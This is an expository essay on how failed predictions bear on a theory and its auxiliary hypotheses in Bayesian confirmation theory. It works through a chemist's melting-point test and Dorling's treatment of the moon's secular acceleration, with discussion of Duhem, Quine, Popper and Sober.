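# Refutation and loss of probability in Bayesian confirmation with auxiliary hypotheses

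## Why a failed prediction does not point to one culprit

Bayesian confirmation theory describes how evidence should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis. It treats confidence as a probability, between 0 and 1, and gives a rule for revising it after an observation. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls it the predominant approach to confirmation in late twentieth-century philosophy of science. One of its standard problems concerns failed predictions. A theory seldom predicts an observation without auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions outside the theory that are needed to derive the prediction. When the prediction fails, the mistake may lie in the theory or in any of these assumptions.

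Some auxiliaries describe background conditions, such as the number of planets in the solar system. Some connect an instrument's reading with the quantity being measured. Others are large theories, such as Strevens's example of general relativity, which astronomers need to calculate how strongly large dark objects would bend light, and so to test whether dark matter consists of such objects. Whether a hypothesis is auxiliary depends on the test, and in other tests general relativity is itself the hypothesis being tested.

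### A sample that does not melt

A chemist has a powder that she believes is compound X, which melts at 80 °C. She heats it with a thermometer in place and watches for melting at 80 °C. Let T be the theory that the powder is compound X, and let A be the auxiliary hypothesis that the thermometer works properly. T and A together entail that she will record melting at 80 °C, which makes that observation a requirement. She records no melting at that temperature. Call this failure F.

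T and A together imply that the powder will melt. It does not melt, so T and A are not both true. Deduction does not settle whether the powder is something else, the thermometer is faulty, or both. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, states the general case. If an observation follows only from T joined to a set of auxiliaries A1 to An, its absence shows that at least one of these claims, T included, is false, but this alone does not show that T is false. A real melting test depends on more auxiliaries than the chemist's. The powder has to be pure, since impurities lower a melting point, and the handbook has to give the right figure for X. The example assumes both and leaves only one auxiliary in doubt.

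In the strict sense, a result refutes a theory if the result is impossible when the theory is true, so that the theory's probability falls to zero. F refutes the pair of T and A because it is impossible if both are true. But F is possible if T is true and the thermometer is bad, since a bad thermometer can show 80 while the powder is still at 70. F therefore disconfirms T without refuting it, which means that T's probability falls but stays above zero.

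### Duhem's thesis

The French physicist Pierre Duhem turned this into a general claim about physics. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, finds the claim first in an 1894 article, some twelve years before the book that made it famous. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of that book, Duhem argues that an experiment can never refute an isolated hypothesis, only a whole group of them. He begins by arguing that a physicist cannot interpret a single instrument reading without a theory of what the instrument measures, so every experiment that uses instruments also relies on such theories. The same is true for chemists and physiologists, who take the physicist's theories on trust when they use instruments such as the thermometer.

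Duhem's first example is Otto Wiener's experiment on polarized light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a polarized ray runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45° should interfere with the incoming beam to give alternating dark and light bands parallel to the glass. He ran the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But to predict the bands, Wiener had also assumed, among much else, that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist can keep Neumann's assumption by measuring intensity by mean potential energy instead. Wiener could blame Neumann's assumption only by treating all the others as beyond doubt. Duhem remarks that when a physicist does this, "the validity of his conclusion is as great as the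 validity of his confidence".

Duhem thought that physicists could have good reasons to give up one hypothesis rather than another after a failed prediction, even when logic did not decide between them. Newton's particle theory of light, with its usual auxiliaries, implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to. But he also held that Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory for years with one correction after another, would have lacked "good sense" if he had held out much longer. Good sense is Duhem's name for the reasons that settle such matters where logic does not. He admitted that it is vague and that people do not all see it at the same time.

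Good sense is also not very dependable. Astronomers who blamed an auxiliary for the odd orbit of Uranus found Neptune, but those who tried the same move for Mercury searched for a planet that did not exist. Einstein's new theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, accepts the notion of good sense but regards it as the start of a problem more than its solution. He adds that Duhem rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity.

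### The Quine-Duhem thesis

W. V. O. Quine (1951) widened Duhem's claim in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, writing that our statements about the external world face experience "only as a corporate body", and that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we adjust enough of the rest. Duhem had meant hypotheses of physics, which physicists test in groups of limited size, whereas Quine's group is the whole of science, including logic and mathematics. Gillies finds this hard to believe, because the astronomers who worked on Uranus relied on many assumptions, but none about why bees collect nectar.

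Writers often conflate Duhem and Quine. The Quine-Duhem thesis, as Strevens calls it, is that no method exists for dividing credit or blame between a theory and its auxiliaries, so evidence counts only for or against them together. Duhem claimed much less, saying that deduction cannot identify the culprit and then naming something else that could. Ariew doubts that Duhem would have approved of the usual wordings of the thesis named after him, and Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that one can deny conclusive falsification, as Duhem did, without implying that a determined defender can always save a hypothesis by changes elsewhere. Strevens's version does not quite match Quine's view either. Quine thought that people do choose among revisions, preferring simple ones and those that disturb the fewest settled beliefs, and he called these preferences pragmatic.

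The difference between the two claims matters because most of the alarming conclusions rest on the stronger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan argued that the holists had shown only that many responses to a failed prediction are logically possible, but had then reasoned as if all of them were equally defensible. The encyclopedia replies on Quine's behalf that the principles that make one response look more reasonable than another are also beliefs we could revise. That may be right about human knowledge as a whole, but it gives the chemist, with her current beliefs about powders and thermometers, no more reason to treat every revision as equally good.

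Karl Popper's picture of science, at least in its simplest form, leaves out the auxiliaries. For Popper, a theory T is scientific because observations can refute it. If T entails O and O turns out false, then T is false. This works only if T entails O without auxiliaries, which, as Worrall points out, Duhem had denied some thirty years earlier. (Popper replied that scientists could treat the auxiliaries as unproblematic background for the time being.) Worrall takes a milder lesson from Duhem, that a failed prediction can still supply good but never conclusive grounds for rejecting T, for instance if there was independent reason to think the auxiliaries more likely to be true than T. Popper's scheme had no room for such judgments of probability.

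### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Suppose the chemist's prior for T, the probability she gives it before the test, is 0.7. Strevens explains such probabilities in terms of bets. Someone with a confidence of 0.7 in T should be willing to stake up to $7 against an opponent's $3 that T is true. The odds on T are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, which here is 7/3, or about 2.33.

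Conditionalization is the rule for moving from the prior to the posterior, the probability after the evidence. If she learns F and nothing else, her new probability for T should equal her old probability for T on the supposition of F:

P_new(T) = P(T | F)

The rule does not follow from the axioms of probability, which constrain a person's probabilities at one moment but not how those probabilities change over time. Strevens recommends the Bayesian approach as a superior choice, "though far from perfect", but does not claim that everyone who declines it is irrational.

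By itself the rule is not much help, because the chemist may have no idea what P(T | F) is. Bayes' theorem gives it in terms of quantities that she can estimate:

P(T | F) = P(F | T) × P(T) / P(F)

The same theorem holds for the negation of T:

P(not-T | F) = P(F | not-T) × P(not-T) / P(F)

Divide the first line by the second. P(F) cancels, and what remains is the odds form of the theorem:

P(T | F) / P(not-T | F) = [P(F | T) / P(F | not-T)] × [P(T) / P(not-T)]

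The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the theory T is true divided by its probability if T is false. A ratio below 1 lowers the probability of T, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The probability of T equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The auxiliary comes in at the likelihoods. How probable a failure is, if the sample really is X, depends on whether the thermometer works, so the chemist has to average over both possibilities:

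P(F | T) = P(F | T and A) × P(A) + P(F | T and not-A) × P(not-A)

She does the same for P(F | not-T). She can use P(A) as the weight in both averages only if T and A are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other. That is a reasonable assumption here, since the contents of the tube have nothing to do with the state of the thermometer. When T and A are not independent, the weights have to be P(A | T) and P(A | not-T).

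### Working the example

The chemist gives A a probability of 0.9. If the thermometer is sound and the sample is X, F cannot happen. If the thermometer is sound and the sample is something else, F has probability 0.8, because 80% of the other candidate compounds do not melt at 80 °C. If the thermometer is broken, she gives F a probability of 0.5 whatever the sample is.

| Sample | Thermometer | Probability before the test | Probability of F in this case | Probability of this case and F |
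|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | sound | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| X | broken | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| not X | sound | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.216 |
| not X | broken | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

Averaging over the thermometer gives the two likelihoods:

P(F | T) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

P(F | not-T) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.77, or about 0.065, so a failure is about fifteen times more probable if the sample is not X. Multiplying the prior odds of 2.33 by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 0.15, which is a probability of about 0.13. The table gives the same answer. F has a total probability of 0.266, of which 0.035 comes from cases where T is true, and 0.035 / 0.266 is about 0.13.

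So T drops from 0.70 to 0.13, which is a large loss but not a refutation. The remaining 0.13 comes entirely from the second row, where the sample is X and the thermometer is broken. Its size depends on how much she trusted the thermometer, much as Duhem's remark about confidence would suggest. If she had given A a probability of 0.99, T would have ended at about 0.014. With A at 0.5, T would have ended at 0.47, and only complete certainty that the thermometer worked would have brought T to zero. The philosopher Jon Dorling proposed in 1979 that calculations of this kind solve Duhem's problem. They at least give a definite answer where deduction gave none, although the chemist had to supply the probabilities herself.

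If the thermometer instead shows the powder melting at 80, the likelihoods are the complements of the earlier ones, 0.95 if T is true and 0.23 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 4.1, and the probability of T rises to 0.91. It stays below 1 because a fifth of the rival compounds also melt at 80, and because a broken thermometer is as likely to show a melting point of 80 as not. Duhem made the related point that eliminating one of two rival theories of light does not prove the other, since no physicist can be sure of having thought of every alternative.

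Conditionalization requires the chemist to be certain of what she recorded. If a smudge leaves her only 90% sure that her notebook says "no melting", she can use a more general rule, which Strevens credits to Richard Jeffrey. She weights the two posteriors by her confidence in each reading, which gives 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.91, or about 0.21. This doubt about the record is separate from doubt about the thermometer, which the calculation already includes through A.

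Before the test she can also work out where she should expect to end up. A failure has probability 0.266 and would leave T at 0.132; a pass has probability 0.734 and would leave it at 0.906. The weighted average is

0.266 × 0.132 + 0.734 × 0.906 = 0.035 + 0.665 = 0.70

which is exactly where she began. This is no accident of the figures chosen. The two products are the probability that T is true and the test fails, and the probability that T is true and the test passes, and together these have to add up to the probability of T. A failure would cost T 0.57 and a pass would gain it only 0.21, but the failure is correspondingly less probable. She cannot design a test that threatens T with a loss if it fails and offers it no gain if it passes.

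## Deciding whether a requirement can refute the theory

It helps to check whether a failed prediction could refute a theory outright before calculating how much it lowers the theory's probability. T still had a probability of 0.13 after the chemist's test failed because one row of her table combined a true theory with a failed test. A failed test can refute a theory only if the table has no such row.

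To check this, she lists every state the auxiliaries could be in. With one auxiliary there are two states, a sound thermometer and a broken one. If she also doubts the purity of the powder and the handbook's figure for X, there are eight. She then averages over the states:

P(F | T) = sum over all states s of P(F | T and s) × P(s | T)

No term in this sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. F therefore refutes T only if F is impossible in every state that has a positive probability given T. If F can happen in even one such state, however improbable, F does not refute T.

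This condition differs slightly from being certain of A. Suppose the only way her thermometer can break is by sticking at 80. If the powder is X, it will melt at some point as she heats it, and a stuck thermometer will show 80 when it does. F is then impossible whether the thermometer is sound or stuck, so F refutes T even though she gives A a probability of only 0.9. Conversely, if she is certain that the thermometer is sound but suspects that the powder is impure, F does not refute T.

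### Three grades of requirement

How T leads to the required observation determines whether a failure can refute it.

Sometimes T entails the observation without any auxiliary hypothesis, so a failed prediction refutes T. Okasha and Thébault, in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?*, describe five dinner guests who hang their hats by the door, and a theory that each will leave with someone else's hat. If one guest leaves with her own, the theory is false.

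More often T entails the observation only together with A, as in the melting test.

In other cases, even if every auxiliary is true, T makes the observation probable but does not entail it, so the observation is a requirement only in a loose sense. Elliott Sober gives an example in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004). An imaginary company in Madison tries a tuberculosis test on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who do not. Three people in the first group and 998 in the second test negative. If T is the theory that a patient has tuberculosis, then a negative result has a probability of about 0.003 given T, even though the test is working as it should.

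| How T leads to the required result | Example | P(F given T) | Can F refute T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T entails it | No guest takes her own hat | 0 | Yes |
| T and A together entail it | The powder melts at 80 °C | 0.05 | Only if F is also impossible in every remaining state where A is false |
| T makes it probable | The tuberculosis test is positive | 0.003 | No |

When a failed requirement does not refute the theory, its grade indicates little about how much probability the theory loses. If the patient's prior probability of tuberculosis is 0.7, a negative result multiplies the odds by 3/998 and leaves a probability of about 0.007, even though tuberculosis does not entail a positive test. The failed melting test left T at 0.13, although T and A together entailed melting.

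A theory can also pass every requirement the observer had in mind and still be refuted by the rest of what she saw. In Okasha and Thébault's example, a scientist stands at the door and sees the first four guests leave with the wrong hats, as the theory requires. But she also sees that guests 1 and 2 have swapped hats, and so have guests 3 and 4. The only hat left belongs to guest 5, so the theory is false. They use the case to insist that a person must conditionalize on the strongest proposition she has learned. If the chemist recorded that the powder melted at 74 °C, "no melting at 80" is only part of what she knows, and she needs the probability of the full record under T and under its rivals.

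### Refutation as a limit

For a requirement that T and A entail together, refutation is the end point of a series. The chemist's other figures stay as they were, and only her confidence in the thermometer changes:

| P(A) | P(F given T) | P(F given not-T) | T after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.797 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

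When her doubt about the thermometer is small, the final probability of T is about 1.5 times that doubt. The factor of 1.5 is her prior odds on T, 7/3, multiplied by 0.5/0.8. Here 0.5 is the probability of F if the powder is X and the thermometer is broken, and 0.8 is the probability of F if the powder is not X and the thermometer is sound. Reducing her doubt to a tenth therefore reduces the final probability of T to about a tenth of what it would have been.

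### Popper's reply, and the number behind a decision

Popper knew that predictions need auxiliaries. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025), an excerpt from his main work on method, he writes that scientists deduce predictions from a theory "with the help of other statements, previously accepted". He thought that the test report also rests on a decision. In a passage reproduced in Stafforini's *quotes scientific methodology*, he writes that every test must stop at some basic statement "which we decide to accept". A basic statement reports a particular observable event, and anyone who doubts it can test it in turn. On this view, logic alone never forces scientists to give up T, because T's falsity follows by deduction only after they agree to rely on the background knowledge and the report.

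The decision is not supposed to be arbitrary. Error Statistics' *Comment on Falsification* (2012) quotes Popper's rule that a theory counts as falsified only when scientists discover "a reproducible effect which refutes the theory". The chemist would have to get the same odd result from the melting test again before counting the theory as falsified.

A Bayesian can answer that accepting A for the test has the same effect on the calculation as setting P(A) to 1. If the chemist's actual probability for A is 0.999, this does almost no harm, since the probability of T would have been 0.0015 anyway. If it is 0.6, the decision lowers the probability of T from 0.41 to zero without further evidence against T. She could describe the thermometer as "accepted" in both cases, so the word doesn't indicate how probable she thinks A is.

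Suppose she repeats the test with a second thermometer, whose faults are independent of the first one's, and again records no melting. By the same calculation, the probability of T falls to about 0.008, and a third such result with a third thermometer lowers it to about 0.0004. This supports Popper's demand for a repeatable effect, but the probability is still not zero. Changing thermometers also doesn't guard against an impure powder, which would spoil all three tests in the same way.

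The Bayesian answer depends on probabilities, and Sober doubts that they are always available. He asks, for example, what the probability of Newton's theory is if there are seven planets. If the answer is just somebody's degree of belief, he argues, the calculation gives nobody else a reason to blame the theory more than the auxiliary, or the auxiliary more than the theory. This seems right for Newton's theory, but it is less of a problem for the chemist, who could find out how often thermometers like hers give wrong readings.

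Popperians can also compare auxiliaries. Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, argues that auxiliaries have measurable degrees of corroboration, Popper's term for how well a hypothesis has stood up to testing. Scientists can use these degrees when deciding what to do, and Rowbottom considers the approach as good as the Bayesian one for this purpose. That may be right, but the approach gives up the idea that accepting an auxiliary is a yes-or-no matter.

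### Why a probability of zero is permanent

Setting P(A) to 1 has another drawback, which may appear only later. Suppose that a week after the test the chemist finds a crack in the thermometer and realizes that it was already broken when she used it. If she had started with P(A) at 0.9, she can go back to the two rows of her table in which the thermometer is broken, which have probabilities of 0.035 for X and 0.015 for something else. The probability of T then returns to 0.035 / 0.050, or 0.70. This matches her original prior, as it should, because a broken thermometer is equally likely to give F whatever the powder is.

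If she had set P(A) to 1, T would be at zero, and conditionalization could not bring it back. For any later evidence E with a positive probability,

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × 0 / P(E) = 0

The odds form gives the same result, since zero odds times any likelihood ratio are still zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the point with log odds. Probabilities of 0 and 1 correspond to infinite log odds, and no finite amount of evidence can move log odds from finite to infinite or back.

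The crack also causes a difficulty for someone who set P(A) to 1. She has given a broken thermometer a probability of zero, so the usual formula for conditioning on it divides by zero. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, use an approach from the statistician Bruno de Finetti that allows conditioning on events of zero probability. With it, a chemist could have decided in advance that T has a probability of 0.7 given a failed test and a broken thermometer, and could use that figure now. But she would have had to consider a broken thermometer beforehand, and accepting A was meant to make that unnecessary.

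The usual advice is to give a prior probability of zero only to what is logically impossible. *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (Cook, 2008) explains that the statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Cook's example is a drunk who claims to predict coin flips. If someone gives this claim a prior probability of zero, its probability will stay at zero however many flips the drunk gets right.

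Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* also forbids a probability of 1 for anything that logic cannot demonstrate. Logic cannot demonstrate that a thermometer works, so a chemist who follows the rule keeps P(A) below 1. The failed melting test can then refute T for her only if F is also impossible with a broken thermometer.

Read strictly, the rule also applies to the recorded result, which is itself an empirical claim, though conditionalization gives it a probability of 1. The scientist at the door may have misread the label in a hat. So even when T entails an observation without auxiliaries, a contrary record reduces T's probability to zero only as long as she treats that record as certain. Doing so is often sensible, but it means that strict refutation by observation is an idealization.

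### Why an improbable result need not count against the theory

Every refutation relies on modus tollens, the rule that "if X then Y" and "not Y" together imply "not X". Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, argues that no probabilistic version of this rule is valid. Such a version would say that a theory is probably false if it made an observation very probable and the observation did not occur. This can seem plausible for cases close to refutation, because refutation is the end of a smooth series in the melting example.

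His simplest counterexample is a card drawn from a deck. If the deck is normal and the draw is random, the probability that the card will not be the seven of hearts is 51/52. But if the card is the seven of hearts, nobody should conclude from this alone that the deck is probably abnormal.

No fixed limit on probability can tell us in general when to reject a theory, because a good theory of many events gives a tiny probability to any exact sequence of them. The biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Sober quotes, proposed such a limit. He would reject any theory on which life had less than one chance in 100 billion billion of arising on earth, a figure he took from the approximate number of planets in the universe. Sober imagines 3,800 spins of a roulette wheel on which double-zero has a probability of 1/38 and comes up 100 times, exactly the expected number. The probability of that particular sequence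 is (1/38)^100 × (37/38)^3700, or roughly 10^-201, which is far below Dawkins's limit, yet the result is no reason to doubt the wheel.

Sober then considers a weaker rule, on which the improbable result at least lowers the theory's probability, but this fails too. In an example he takes from the statistician Richard Royall, a valet brings one of two urns. White balls make up 2% of the first urn and 0.0001% of the second. T is the theory that he has brought the first urn. T gives a probability of 0.98 to drawing a ball that is not white, so a white ball is a failure in the loose sense. But a white ball is 20,000 times more probable under T than under the alternative. If the two urns were equally probable at the start, drawing a white ball raises the probability of T from 0.5 to 0.99995.

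Sober concludes that such evidence can only favor one hypothesis over another. He makes an exception for theories that entail an observation, since its absence rules them out without any comparison. R. A. Fisher, who developed significance testing, had said that when a result occurs that a theory makes very improbable, either a rare chance has occurred or the theory is false. Sober accepts this but denies that it amounts to evidence against the theory. Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, disputes the broader charge that modus tollens loses its force when made probabilistic. Regardless of the merits of significance tests, calculating a posterior requires P(F | not-T), which cannot be derived from P(F | T).

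People can shift from one grade of requirement to another without noticing. Sober's main target is Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, who writes that no direct, gradual route leads to certain complex biochemical systems. If evolutionary theory entailed that such systems cannot exist, their existence would refute it. Two sentences later, however, Behe says only that the hurdles for gradual evolution get higher as the systems become more complex. That is a claim about low probability, and to use it against evolutionary theory he would have to say how probable the same systems are if someone designed them, which Sober finds he does not do.

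This does not conflict with the chemist's series, because she kept the prior fixed while P(F | not-T) stayed between 0.68 and 0.8. The probability of T fell because a failure was much more likely if T was false than if T was true. Another theory might also have a prior of 0.7 and give a failure a probability of 0.05. If a failure has a probability of only 0.01 when that theory is false, observing one raises the theory's probability to 0.92.

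### A valid bound, and how to misuse it

There is nevertheless a correct probabilistic relative of modus tollens. Wagner proved it in *Modus Tollens Probabilized* (2004), and Wallmann and Kleiter restate it with a proof. Let O be the required result, so that F is its absence. The probability that O and T are both true cannot exceed the probability of O:

P(O | T) × P(T) = P(O and T) ≤ P(O)

Dividing by P(O | T) gives an upper limit for the theory:

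P(T) ≤ P(O) / P(O | T)

The same argument with F in place of O gives P(T) ≤ P(F) / P(F | T), and the lower of the two limits applies. Before the test, the chemist has P(O) = 0.734 and P(O | T) = 0.95, so P(T) can be at most 0.77. Her prior of 0.7 is within this limit. If she held P(O | T) = 0.95 and P(O) = 0.1 at the same time, P(T) could be at most 0.105.

Wagner's theorem resembles the rule that Sober rejected, but all the probabilities in the theorem belong to one person at one moment. Sober's examples take P(O | T) from before the observation and P(O) from after it. Once someone has seen the seven of hearts, the probability that the card is something else is zero, both unconditionally and given that the deck is normal. The limit is then 0/0, which is undefined and doesn't constrain the probability that the deck is normal. Anyone who keeps the old 51/52 in the denominator gets a limit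 of zero, and would have to conclude that the deck is not normal whichever card was drawn.

The chemist could make the same mistake with her smudged notebook. She is 90% sure of "no melting", so her new probability for O is 0.1, and Jeffrey's rule put T at 0.21. If she instead divides the new 0.1 by the old 0.95, she concludes that T is at most 0.105. That cannot be right, because if she were certain of "no melting", T would be at 0.13, and being unsure whether the test failed should not lower T's probability more than being certain that it did.

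She wrongly assumes that P(O | T) is still 0.95. Jeffrey's rule keeps P(T | F) and P(T | O) fixed, so P(O | T) has to change. The new probability that O and T are both true is 0.1 × 0.906, and dividing this by T's new probability, 0.21, gives about 0.43. Wagner's limit is then 0.1 / 0.43, or about 0.23, and the correct answer of 0.21 is below it. The bound is useful for checking that a set of probabilities is consistent, but it is not a rule for updating them.

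In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey says that ordinary conditioning is right only if a person now fully believes the proposition and its relevance to everything else has not changed. His more general rule drops the first condition but keeps the second. A coffee stain meets the second condition because it makes the entry harder to read without affecting what the entry would show about the powder. But if the smudge is dye that was already leaking from the thermometer during the test, then the thermometer was broken, neither entry would have been evidence about the powder, and her probability for T should return to 0.70.

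Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, objects that Jeffrey's rule also fails when later information undercuts an earlier experience. Suppose the chemist learns that the lamp over her desk was flickering when she read the notebook. She ought to become less sure that it said "no melting". But before she read it, the lamp's state was independent of what the notebook said, and Jeffrey's rule preserves that independence, so conditionalizing on the flickering leaves her at 90%. Konek proposes a different updating rule. The chemist could also treat the lamp as another auxiliary, list its states with the others, and take as her evidence only how the entry looked to her.

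## Calculating how far the theory and the auxiliary fall

The chemist's failed test lowered P(T) from 0.70 to 0.13, and it lowered P(A), the probability that the thermometer is sound, by much less. Of the 0.266 total probability of a failure, 0.216 came from the row with a sound thermometer and a powder that is not X, so P(A) fell from 0.90 to 0.216 / 0.266, or 0.81.

In the best-known Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem, the auxiliary hypothesis takes nearly all of the loss of probability. Jon Dorling worked out this example, from nineteenth-century astronomy, in *Bayesian personalism, the methodology of scientific research programmes, and Duhem's problem* (1979). In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), he simplified the calculation and found that he had partly misjudged the reason for its result.

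### The moon's secular acceleration

Records of ancient eclipses imply that the moon now orbits the Earth slightly faster than it did in antiquity. Astronomers call this gradual change the moon's secular acceleration. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained it by gravity alone.

The chapter *Adams* in the popular history *Great Astronomers* describes the mechanism. When the moon is between the earth and the sun, the sun pulls the moon harder than it pulls the earth. When the moon is on the far side, the sun pulls the earth harder. Both effects widen the gap, so on average the sun loosens the earth's hold on the moon. The size of this effect depends on the shape of the earth's orbit, which the other planets are gradually making rounder. As the orbit gets rounder, the effect weakens, and the moon draws in a little and moves faster. Laplace's figure for this acceleration agreed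 closely with the observed one, and for about fifty years nobody questioned it.

Then John Couch Adams found, in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion* (1853), that Laplace had not carried his approximation far enough. He began the paper by remarking how easy it is in such work to neglect things that turn out to matter a great deal. The corrected calculation accounted for only about half of the observed acceleration. *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion*, an 1862 memoir, reached exactly the same result by a new method, so an error in Adams's algebra was an unlikely explanation for the discrepancy.

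Newton's theory could still be true if something else accounted for the missing half, and the earth's rotation was a good candidate. If the tides slow the earth's rotation, the days get longer, and the moon covers more of its orbit per day even if its own speed stays the same.

In this case T is the part of Newtonian theory that Laplace and Adams used. A is the hypothesis that tidal friction is too small to appreciably affect the moon's apparent motion. In Dorling's later version, A also covers winds, mountain building and changes in the upper atmosphere, and holds that all these influences together account for no more than about a tenth of the observed rate. F is the observed acceleration, about twice what T and A together imply.

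The case is useful because the observations stayed the same while the theory's prediction changed. Scientists had regarded Laplace's agreement with the data as a triumph. When Adams showed that the agreement was spurious, they treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment and gave up A, which they had found plausible. Imre Lakatos held that scientists routinely shield the core of a research programme by changing the auxiliaries around it, and many commentators took such behaviour as a sign that science is not altogether rational. Dorling asked whether someone with reasonable prior probabilities should have reacted the same way.

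### Deriving the two formulas

The derivation starts from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, with both likelihoods averaged over A:

new odds of T = [P(F | T and A) P(A) + P(F | T and not-A) P(not-A)] / [P(F | not-T and A) P(A) + P(F | not-T and not-A) P(not-A)] × old odds of T

Like the chemist, Dorling assumes that T and A are independent before the result is known. He thinks this is true in the moon example, and that in other realistic cases one can usually make it true by stating A narrowly enough.

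T and A together imply a different acceleration, so the first term in the numerator is zero.

Dorling's other main assumption is that if A is false, F is equally probable whether T is true or false. If some unmeasured influence is changing the earth's rotation, astronomers cannot use any theory of gravity to calculate its size, so a prediction from any theory would match the observed value only by luck. He puts the probability of a match with the right sign and accurate to about 10% at 1/20. We will call this probability k.

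The remaining likelihood is that of F if T is false but A is true. Most rivals to Newton's theory could not produce an acceleration of this kind at all. Dorling lets r stand for the share of the rivals that could, weighting each rival by its probability. Even these rivals would have to hit the observed value, so the likelihood is r × k. Substituting all this gives

new odds of T = k P(not-A) / [r k P(A) + k P(not-A)] × old odds of T

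The k cancels. Dividing top and bottom by P(not-A) leaves

**new odds of T = old odds of T / (1 + r × odds of A)**

The same steps for the auxiliary give

new odds of A = [0 × P(T) + r k P(not-T)] / k × old odds of A

**new odds of A = r × P(not-T) × old odds of A**

A vaguer observation would have left T and the auxiliary with the same probabilities, because k has disappeared from both formulas. Dorling had expected the precision of the measurement to matter. It would have mattered if the prediction had succeeded, because a rival would then have had only about one chance in twenty of matching the figure by luck. Dorling says that this would have strengthened T roughly twentyfold. That would raise its odds from 9 to 180, a probability of 0.994.

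### Which of the two gets the blame

Dorling sets r at 1/50, which he considers generous to the rivals. The figure is his estimate of how a typical mid-nineteenth-century scientist would have spread belief over the alternatives to Newton, including those nobody had yet thought of, and not a count of theories. Most of the serious alternatives had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, and these yield no long-term acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could yield it, but Laplace had shown that for one appealing class of them the effect would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light.

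With P(T) = 0.9 and P(A) = 0.6, the odds are 9 and 1.5:

new odds of T = 9 / (1 + 0.02 × 1.5) = 9 / 1.03 = 8.74, so P(T) = 0.897

new odds of A = 0.02 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.003, so P(A) = 0.003

T loses almost none of its probability, while A's falls close to zero. Dorling thought that T's much higher prior probability was an important part of the explanation, until he varied the priors. The last two rows of the table use his priors with a different r.

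| P(T) before | P(A) before | r | P(T) after | P(A) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1/50 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

In the second and third rows, A starts out more probable than T but still loses more probability. Dorling concludes that it is "quite wrong" to expect the most probable member of a refuted group to lose the least. The losses depend far more on how well the alternatives to T explain the result than on which hypothesis started out more probable. If hardly any of those alternatives can explain the result while keeping A, rejecting T helps very little, because A would probably have to be rejected too.

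When r is 1, the formulas reduce to multiplying the odds of T by P(not-A) and the odds of A by P(not-T). This happens in a crucial experiment, where T's rivals predict the result that T and A together rule out. Here the naive expectation is correct, and the less probable hypothesis falls further.

The same formulas apply to the chemist's case. In general, r is the probability of F if T is false and A is true, divided by the probability of F if A is false. For her, r is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. It can exceed 1 because a broken thermometer produces a failure only half the time. The odds of T become 2.33 / (1 + 1.6 × 9), which gives a probability of 0.13, as before. The odds of A become 1.6 × 0.3 × 9, which gives a probability of 0.81.

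Suppose that 99% of the other candidate compounds also melt at 80 °C. Then r is 0.01 / 0.5, which is Dorling's 1/50. With the same priors and the same failed test, the probability of T would fall only from 0.70 to 0.66, while that of the auxiliary about the thermometer would fall from 0.90 to 0.05. That seems right, since almost any candidate compound in the tube should have melted.

### How far the figures can be trusted

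Dorling stresses that nobody can recover exact nineteenth-century degrees of belief, so the conclusion must hold under reasonable changes to the inputs. He thinks P(A) would have ranged from a little below a half to about 0.99 among scientists of the time. The right value for P(T) depends partly on how T is defined, because a scientist might accept Newton's theory for the solar system but not for arbitrarily large distances or speeds.

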